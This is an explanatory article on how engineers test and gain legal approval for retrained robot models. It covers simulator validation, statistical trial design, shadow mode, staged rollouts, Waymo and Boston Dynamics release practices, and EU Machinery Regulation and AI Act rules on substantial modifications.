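Each recorded fleet incident can become a permanent test. The team runs the stored sensor data through both the old and retrained models, keeping the original timing, including any gaps. Replaying the data at a steady rate would have hidden a fault in Tesla cars that made the networks run irregularly after a car woke from standby.

A recording of the robot running the previous version is a fair test of the retrained version only up to the point where the two would have acted differently. Suppose the previous version began braking 1.5 metres from a worker, and the retrained version would have begun at 2.5 metres. Images recorded after the 2.5-metre point come from a robot that was closer to the worker and moving faster than the retrained one would have been. The team can use the recording to judge the first decision that differs, but needs a simulator to work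 out what would have happened next.

If the team trains the model on an incident and then replays that incident as a test, a pass may only mean that the model has memorised it. To find out whether the model has learned anything more general, the team should keep similar incidents from other aisles or shifts out of training and test on those.

### How well do simulators predict real results?

Physics simulators calculate movement from equations and need a digital model of every object. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used a video-generating model instead. They fine-tuned the model, Veo, on robot data to predict what a robot's four cameras would record after a given series of movements. The policy chooses its next movements from these generated images, which makes the test closed loop.

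The experiment tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. It used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second attempt had succeeded. Across all its experiments, the team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately in familiar scenes, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. Engineers could therefore use it to compare versions, but not to show that a robot succeeds, for example, 95% of the time.

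The researchers also edited images of the scenes and then recreated the edited scenes in reality. They tested the best policy on four changes: a new background, a small soft toy on the table, a large one, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would cause the most trouble and the toys the least. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

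The study measured ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation. For each condition, this metric takes the largest real difference in success rate between that condition and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages the results. The value was 0.06. With four conditions, one swapped pair whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points would give this value. A retrained version often differs from the previous one by less than that, so a simulator this accurate may find a large regression but can't rule out a small one.

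The simulator is also useful for scenes that would be dangerous to stage. In one, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" while a person's hand was near the block, and the simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the simulated robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. They give examples rather than a success rate, so it is unclear how many of the other unsafe actions seen in simulation the real robot would repeat.

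Contact with small objects is still hard to simulate, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. An eight-second attempt is also too short to test how the robot performs over a long shift or whether errors slowly build up.

Before trusting a simulator, a team can run the previous version in it and compare the results with the fleet's records. If the simulated arm drops 3% of cartons and the real one drops 8%, the simulator is omitting something that affects drops. Matching results are encouraging but do not fully validate the simulator for the update, because the retrained arm may move in ways the previous version never did.

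### Timing and stopping on the real robot

The timing test should use the exact model that will go into service, after any compression, on the robot's own computer with all its other software running. It should include crowded scenes and last long enough for the computer to heat up. At 30 images a second, the arm processes 864,000 images in an eight-hour shift. A delay that affects one image in 100,000 will occur about nine times per shift, but a test of 1,000 images has about a 1% chance of catching it.

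The team can measure the delay from camera to motor with a flashing light, as Bricher and Müller did. A second test should also include the time the detector takes to confirm a person, using a dummy that enters the arm's path standing, crouching and partly hidden. The team records the time from the dummy's entry to the start of braking and keeps the longest result for each case.

The team should measure stopping distance with the heaviest permitted load, the arm in its least favourable position and the robot moving at the highest speed the retrained policy can reach. Pressing the stop button tests only the brakes, but using a test dummy to trigger the stop tests detection, computing and braking together. The team can then compare the stopping distance from the dummy test with the protective separation distance in the safety case.

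If a laser scanner triggers the stop, the old measurements may still apply as long as the speed, load and reach have not changed.

### How many physical trials are enough?

In supervised trials, the arm handles real cartons at reduced speed while a person stands outside its reach with a stop button. Dummies replace co-workers. The team should alternate between the old and retrained versions so that changes in daylight or gripper wear affect both equally. Preferably, whoever scores the attempts should not know which version is running.

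If the retrained arm completes 300 independent attempts without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. After n attempts without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. If the arm fails once, the team would need about 470 attempts to support the same 1% limit.

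At a failure rate of 1%, an arm that handles 1,000 cartons a day could drop ten of them. That may be tolerable, but a 1% rate of failing to detect people would be far too high.

Comparing two versions takes even more attempts. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of attempts per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 · √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

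Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates, and m is their average. The table assumes each attempt takes three minutes, including resetting the scene.

| True success rates | Attempts per version | Robot time for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 85% | 140 | 14 hours |
| 95% and 90% | 435 | 44 hours |
| 95% and 94% | about 8,200 | 34 days without a break |

Physical trials can't establish very low rates of dangerous failure. Showing that a robot meets a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours would take roughly three million hours of testing without one, as calculated earlier, so the evidence has to come mainly from safeguards that don't depend on the retrained model.

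### Stopping early without fooling yourself

A team that planned 50 attempts per version may find the result unclear and want to add 20 more. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after each addition makes a false alarm more likely, because each repeat is another chance to find a difference that is only luck. Testing five times at even intervals raises a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% to about 14%.

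Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed STEP, a statistical test that accounts for repeated checks of the results during testing. The team testing the robot first chooses an acceptable error rate and a maximum number of attempts. After each pair of attempts, one with each version, the number of successes so far determines whether to stop in favour of one version or continue. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the result is inconclusive. STEP needed up to 32% fewer attempts than earlier sequential tests.

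Its successor, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit and continuous measurements, such as how smoothly the arm moved. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe it as a running total of evidence. To test whether the previous version is better than the retrained one, the total starts at 1, and each pair of attempts changes it as follows:

new total = old total · (1 + ξ · (previous version's score − retrained version's score))

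Scores lie between 0 and 1. Before each pair, the test uses only earlier results to set ξ, which also lies between 0 and 1. With ξ = 0.5, the total grows by half if the previous version succeeds and the retrained one fails, and halves if the reverse happens. With the same ξ, the total grows by 10% if the previous version scores 0.8 and the retrained one 0.6. A success-or-failure test might record both of those attempts as failures, which would give no evidence of a difference between them.

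For an error rate of 5%, the test stops when the total reaches 20. If the previous version is no better, the total does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks it.

Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to existing trials that compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one. In simulation, a fixed plan of 200 attempts per policy on each of five tasks needed 2,000 attempts. STEP, which uses only success and failure, needed 1,280. N-SCORE with partial credit needed 598, 70% fewer than the fixed plan. On real robots, the fixed plan needed 500 attempts, STEP 376 and N-SCORE 286. Much of N-SCORE's advantage came from using partial credit, since an older sequential method did about as well with the same scores.

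A team that compares a retrained model with its predecessor may save less testing, because similar versions take longer to tell apart. N-SCORE was inconclusive on one simulated task and one real one. Both tests also compare averages, so they won't show that the retrained arm has become better with boxes but worse with bottles unless the team tests these separately.

### Why "no difference found" does not mean "no worse"

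Suppose the previous version succeeds in 48 of 50 attempts and the retrained version in 44 of 50. The difference is not statistically significant by an ordinary test, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of four successes. But the usual 95% confidence interval for the true difference in success rate runs from about 3 percentage points in the retrained version's favour to about 18 against it, so the team has too little data to rule out a serious loss.

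To claim that the retrained version is no worse than the old one, the team must choose before testing the largest drop in success rate it would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. The retrained version passes only if the entire confidence interval for the drop is below that margin. If both versions have a true success rate of 95%, the team needs about 300 attempts per version for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 1,900 with a margin of 2.

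The retrained version fails a non-inferiority test if the data are too sparse. An ordinary test for a difference is less likely to find one when data are sparse, so a team that wanted to approve its update could improve the odds by running fewer trials.

A 5-point margin might be acceptable for dropped cartons, but a team should not accept the same loss in detecting people just because the average stays within the margin. The team should examine every case where the retrained model newly misses a person and check whether it also misses other people in similar postures.

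### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the retrained version runs on live sensor data while the previous version keeps control of the robot. Software saves the moments when the two versions disagree, and people review them. If 500 arms work around the clock and someone steps into each arm's path once every 200 hours, a week in shadow mode includes about 420 such events. If the retrained version detects the person every time and the events are independent, the team can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 0.7% of them.

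Comparing the two versions does not show when both miss a person. To help find these cases, the team can also review moments when the laser scanner registered something close by and neither version detected a person.

Shadow mode is more informative for a detector than for a learned policy. If the retrained policy proposes moving the arm left while the previous policy moves it right, the next image comes from the right-hand path. As with a replayed incident, the team can compare the two policies' choices but can't see where the retrained policy would have taken the arm.

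Running two models also uses more computing power. If they share a computer, the team has to check that the retrained model does not slow the one in control.

### A small release and a way back

After these tests, the retrained version can take control of a few robots. Suppose the operator starts with 5 of 500 arms. The table gives the chance that a fault will occur at least once in a week of continuous work.

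| Average time between faults on one robot | 5 robots | 50 robots | 500 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10,000 hours | 8% | 57% | over 99% |
| 100,000 hours | 0.8% | 8% | 57% |

A week without faults on the first five arms is weak evidence that rare faults are absent. Starting with five arms mainly limits the effect of a common fault to five machines instead of 500. The first group should include arms from different sites and with different gripper revisions, because many problems would not appear on five new arms in the brightest aisle.

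Before the release, the operator should decide what will trigger a return to the previous version and who can order it. Triggers might include a failure to detect a person, any contact with a person, or a 50% rise in protective stops. Each arm should come to a safe stop before it changes version, because switching in the middle of a movement could cause a sudden jump.

Reverting to the old model needs a separate test. Restoring the old weights does not undo any changes the update made to the decision threshold, the scaling of movements or the camera bracket, so the operator has to keep the complete old configuration and check that it still works with the current hardware. Co-workers also need to know which version is running, or they may rely on a pause that the arm no longer makes.

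Restoring the previous version also brings back its faults. If the team retrained the detector because it missed people in a dim aisle, the operator should close that aisle to the robot while it runs the old version.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo decides whether a software release is ready for its driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types.

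The review uses twelve criteria. Some concern the work behind the release, such as hazard analysis, cybersecurity and resolving known bugs. Others concern the car's predicted behaviour, including collisions, traffic rules, unnecessary stops and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests whether its car avoids a collision when another road user does something surprising. Engineers can compare the result with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, so a good result with other vehicles can't make up for a bad one with pedestrians. As a separate criterion, Waymo estimates collisions per million miles from real and simulated events and checks whether the new release does worse than earlier ones.

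Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation. The person responsible for each evaluation method reports the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides whether and how to release the software. The board can limit the total mileage, assign more of the miles to places where the car has already performed well, and stagger the rollout.

The twelve criteria have no fixed order of priority, and the decision involves judgement rather than a simple pass mark. Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, write that a single event can block a release and has done so. They do not publish the targets, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the review is.

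The software release that led to the school-bus recall came out a few months after these guidelines. If that release went through the review, the review did not detect the fault, even though compliance with traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria.

### How Boston Dynamics updated Spot's walking

Spot is a four-legged robot that inspects factories and other sites. Its earlier walking software compared dozens of possible movements in less than a millisecond and selected the one with the highest score. The robot fell only once in hundreds of hours on average, but engineers found it hard to correct one kind of fall without risking worse performance elsewhere. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company replaced part of this software with a learned policy that works with a conventional controller.

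The company trained the policy in more than a million simulations with varied stairs, ground and friction. It then tested the policy in simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, for instance by making the floor more slippery until the robot could no longer cross it reliably. Engineers checked that the policy improved in the intended scenarios and did no worse in hundreds of others that the existing software handled well.

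Engineers next ran the policy on an internal fleet of Spots that walk indoors and outdoors, on stairs and in simulated weather, for a combined 2,000 hours a week. When a robot falls and engineers can reproduce the fall in simulation, they add it to either the training or the test scenarios. Customers received the policy after thousands of hours of simulated and real operation.

This fleet is large enough to measure the rate of ordinary falls. If the old software fell once every 400 hours and the new software half as often, running each for eight weeks would produce about 40 and 20 falls, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But it would take this fleet 29 years of operation to show that a dangerous failure occurs less than once per million hours.

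Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, both in its own fleet and with customers, but gives no fall rates for the new policy. Fall rates don't measure how the robot behaves around people, so the company would need to test that separately, for example by measuring how far Spot travels after a stop command and how close it comes to someone on a staircase.

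## When does the law require a new assessment?

A retrained robot may need a new legal assessment even after passing its tests, and the law may not require one for every dangerous update. For robots sold in the EU, the main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers warehouse arms and most other working robots, but not type-approved cars, aircraft, or household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment.

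Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the robot meets the regulation's health and safety requirements. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. For some products, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess them.

### What counts as a substantial modification?

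A substantial modification obliges whoever makes it to assess the robot again. Under the European Union's definition, a change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the robot has gone on sale or entered service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The robot then needs extra guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

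Retraining is a digital change, so it can qualify, but the condition about guards excludes many dangerous updates. If a retrained detector misses more crouching workers and the remedy is to restore the old model, nobody adds a guard, so the update probably does not meet the definition. It can meet the definition if the remedy is a second laser scanner connected to the safety controller. The regulation's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the articles, use the looser phrase "new significant protective measures", so a court might interpret the definition more broadly.

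An update that isn't a substantial modification can still break the law. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its robots do not conform must correct, withdraw or recall them, and must inform the authorities if the robots present a risk. Employers have separate duties under workplace safety law.

The exemption for planned changes is generous. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it puts the robot on the market. The regulation does not specify how detailed the plan for these updates must be. A statement that the models will be improved from time to time might be enough on a lenient reading, but a manufacturer would find it easier to defend a plan that names the kind of data, the tests and the permitted changes in behaviour.

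### Who becomes the manufacturer?

Anyone who carries out a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer of the modified robot. A warehouse operator that does so must prepare the technical documentation, complete the conformity assessment, declare on its own responsibility that the robot conforms, and keep the documents for at least ten years. If the change affects only one machine in a connected production line, these duties cover only that machine. People who modify their own robots for non-professional use are exempt.

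The threshold is lower for importers and distributors. They take on a manufacturer's duties if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected", even if the change doesn't require a new guard.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies share the work. An operator might collect the images, pay an outside firm to fine-tune the model, and then install the updated model without the firm's help. The regulation places the duties on the person who "carries out" the modification, but does not specify which of these steps counts as carrying it out. The companies should agree before the update who will assess the robot, although an authority may not accept their agreement.

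### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen network?

Manufacturers can assess most machines without a notified body. Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that require one, and two entries concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components that perform a safety function through "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", even if only part of their behaviour evolves. The other covers machines with such systems built in.

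A grasping model is outside both entries if it performs no safety function. A person detector that triggers the stop does perform one, so whether the entries cover it depends on what "self-evolving" means. The term could cover only models that keep learning in service, or it could also cover models that engineers have trained once and frozen.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. If every trained network were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. The recitals also exclude software that is incapable of learning or evolving, and a frozen network cannot change itself.

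The European Union's reasons for involving a notified body support the wide reading. They include opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen detector has both characteristics. The recitals also exclude software "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which is an odd description of a network that learned to recognise people from examples.

Regular retraining makes the distinction less clear. In *Learning while Deploying*, each robot's copy of the policy was fixed between updates, but the robots and the central computer together kept changing the fleet's behaviour using its own experience. If such a model performed a safety function, it would be hard to argue that the system was not self-evolving. The argument for calling a detector self-evolving is much weaker if engineers retrain it twice a year and test it before release.

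The practical consequences depend on whether the manufacturer sells the detector separately or builds it into a robot:

| Person detector | If it is self-evolving | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a safety component | Notified body required | Manufacturer may assess it alone only if specific standards cover all the relevant requirements |
| Built into a robot | Notified body required for the detector | Manufacturer can usually assess it alone |

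The relevant standards are harmonised standards, which the EU has recognised as a way to meet its legal requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that none yet addresses AI under the Machinery Regulation. A separately sold detector would therefore probably need assessment by a notified body under either reading. Whether anyone outside the company examines a detector built into a robot may depend on which reading is used.

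### What official guidance has appeared?

Notified bodies publish recommendation sheets to keep their work consistent. The sheets in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (May 2026) state that when a machine has a built-in self-evolving safety system, the notified body assesses only that system. They do not define "self-evolving".

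This keeps the assessment manageable, but many effects of retraining appear elsewhere in the robot. In Waymo's school-bus case, new predictions caused problems by interacting with an older feature. The manufacturer still has to assess such interactions itself.

According to another sheet, the certificates that notified bodies issue after examining a product type last at most five years from the date of issue, but manufacturers can't use them before 20 January 2027. A certificate issued on 20 July 2026 would therefore be usable for at most four and a half years.

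The European Commission is also writing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a compliance company's page updated on 11 November 2026, only four chapters have appeared. An expert group endorsed them on 5 November. One covers protection against tampering and parts of the rules on control systems, and the others cover seats, vibration and overhead power lines. The guide's editors had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions. The Commission expects to publish the complete guide in the fourth quarter of 2026 but has given no date.

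### Rules for control systems

Under the health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment. The control system must prevent the robot or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the robot is learning.

A workable interpretation of this is that a person detector may learn in service within limits that the manufacturer has shown to be safe. A strict reading would allow very little learning, because almost any change to the detector's weights could make it miss someone. But Annex I provides an assessment route for self-evolving safety systems, so the European Union cannot have meant to ban them all. Self-evolving robots must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them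 at any time.

The law also requires records. A robot must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Its control system must allow logging of interventions and of each version of the safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after the upload. If a robot has self-evolving behaviour and a software-based safety system, it must also be able to record data on that system's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.

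An investigator could use these logs to find out which detector was running when an arm failed to stop, which public accounts of incidents often omit. However, the regulation provides for the five-year log and the decision data only so that manufacturers can demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. It does not give injured workers or researchers a right to see these records.

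### Three updates to the warehouse arm

Suppose the manufacturer retrains a robot arm's grasping model for a new type of carton, while a separate laser scanner still stops the arm. If the manufacturer planned such updates and covered them in its risk assessment, the retraining is not a substantial modification. The manufacturer still has to check that the arm does not move faster, carry more or reach further than the scanner's settings allow. If it did not plan the update, and the arm now reaches so far into the aisle that it needs a second scanner and a modified safety controller, the manufacturer has to repeat the conformity assessment, but can do so without a notified body.

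In the second case, the manufacturer retrains the person detector that triggers the stop. A planned update is again not a substantial modification, but if a notified body has certified the detector as a product type, the manufacturer must report every modification that may affect its conformity and obtain an addition to the certificate. New weights will nearly always count as such a modification, because the old test results no longer show which people the detector detects.

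This approval rule clearly applies to detectors the manufacturer sells with the new weights. It is less clear how the rule applies to arms already in a warehouse, where the legal test is whether the update is a substantial modification. A manufacturer that uses one model for its whole fleet would be wise to obtain the addition before sending the update to anyone.

In the third case, the warehouse operator fine-tunes the detector on images from its dim aisle without involving the manufacturer. The change is unplanned, so its legal status depends on whether it creates or increases a risk that calls for new guards. The operator can't know this without testing the retrained detector, so it has to do much of the technical work before it knows whether the law requires a new assessment.

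If the change is substantial, the operator becomes the manufacturer and needs documentation for a model it did not build. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the documentation includes, where appropriate, a description of the data and of how the system was developed, tested and validated. The operator can describe its own images, but the original manufacturer may be the only one who knows what data the detector was previously trained on.

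The original manufacturer must also design the control system to prevent operators from making dangerous changes. The manufacturer could lock the detector, or provide a fine-tuning tool that rejects any version that fails a fixed set of tests. Fine-tuning with that tool would be a planned change, which the manufacturer would have to cover in the original risk assessment.

### How the AI Act now applies to robots

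The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including some that serve as safety components of products. A robot with an AI-based person detector could have fallen under both that act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changes this.

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For products under Section B, manufacturers face similar requirements mainly through the product laws. The new regulation moves machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP explains that the Commission must now add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, through a delegated act, which is a law the Commission adopts under powers given by Parliament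 and the Council. Until harmonised standards or common specifications on AI exist for machinery, manufacturers can use those adopted for the AI Act.

According to the online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the delegated act must carry over the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. It must also carry over the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Incident reporting could make failures of warehouse robots more visible to authorities.

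The list does not include Article 43, which contains the AI Act's rule on changes fixed in advance. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if the system keeps learning after sale, changes the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This rule requires more precision than the Machinery Regulation, which exempts any change the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

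The AI Act also has a lower threshold for unplanned changes. A modification is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose, even if no new guard is needed. A retrained detector that no longer met its accuracy requirement could trigger a new assessment under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. Unless the EU also changes the Machinery Regulation's definition of substantial modification, the move to Section B leaves robots subject to the higher threshold.

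Article 43(4) still applies to high-risk systems that remain directly under the AI Act. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in Section A products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Medical devices remain in Section A, so Article 43(4) could cover a surgical robot, but it would not directly cover the warehouse arm.

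### How other rules handle updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. It can then make changes within the plan without a new marketing submission. For a surgical robot that recognises blood vessels, a plan might allow retraining on images from additional hospitals as long as accuracy stays above a set limit for each type of vessel. Using the robot for a different kind of operation would fall outside the plan.

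UN Regulation 156, which the EU and many other countries use when approving vehicles, requires approval of a carmaker's update process and checks on individual updates. The carmaker needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its software update management system. Before each update, it must check whether the change affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If so, it may need to get that approval extended before releasing the update. The vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails.

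US federal law does not require carmakers to get approval before releasing ordinary software updates. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must recall them if a safety defect appears. Tesla could therefore begin correcting its cars' false emergency stops within about a day, but an update can also reach public roads before any regulator has examined it.

Industrial robots also have their own standard, ISO 10218:2025. Following it does not in itself mean a robot is approved, but a manufacturer that claims to follow it must ensure the claim is still true after retraining. For example, if a retrained detector makes the robot take longer to stop, the manufacturer must measure the new response time and correct the figure in the instruction handbook.

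### Should regulators approve changes in advance?

The main argument for advance approval is that delay can also cause harm. Suppose a fleet of 500 arms works 24 hours a day, and someone steps into each arm's path once every 200 hours. That happens 3,360 times across the fleet in eight weeks. If the current detector misses one person in 1,000 and a retrained version misses one in 2,000, keeping the current detector in use during an eight-week review means missing about 1.7 more people.

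But the retrained version might instead have an unnoticed fault that makes it miss one person in 200. Releasing it immediately would then add about 13.4 missed people over the same eight weeks. If more than about one update in nine has such a fault, the review prevents more misses than it causes. This assumes that the review always catches the fault and that nobody would otherwise notice it within the eight weeks.

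An operator can make the wait for a review safer by slowing the arms or closing the aisle where the old detector performs badly. But the more faults the manufacturer's own tests catch, the fewer are left for an outside reviewer to find. A review also adds little if the assessor only reads the manufacturer's average accuracy figures.

The main argument against advance approval is that a plan can specify how a team will retrain a model, but not which errors the new model will make. Two training runs on the same data can produce different negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A plan that allows "retraining on similar images" therefore does not limit how dangerous the new errors can be. Permission should depend on measured results, such as the new version's detections on a protected test set and its longest reaction time. The regulator should also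 be able to replace the test set, because a team that uses it for many updates will gradually learn how to pass it.

The Machinery Regulation already offers something close to advance approval. A manufacturer can choose full quality assurance, in which a notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for design, manufacture and testing, rather than examining each product type. The regulation does not explain how this would work for models that change every month, and the Commission's guide would be a good place to explain it.

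Advance approval of an update plan is the better choice for a grasping model behind an independent, safety-rated stop, provided the plan limits speed, load and reach. A mistake will usually damage a carton, and repeated outside reviews would delay useful repairs. The case for assessing each version is stronger for a detector that triggers the stop, because a single regression can remove the protection from every robot in the fleet. Urgent corrections could be deployed before assessment, with the robots running more slowly until an assessor has examined the new version.

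No one can assess each version of a safety model that changes every few minutes. A regulator could approve such a model only if a fixed safeguard outside it kept people safe whatever the model learned. Without that safeguard, the manufacturer should collect data while the robot is in service, train the model separately, and release a fixed version that someone can test.
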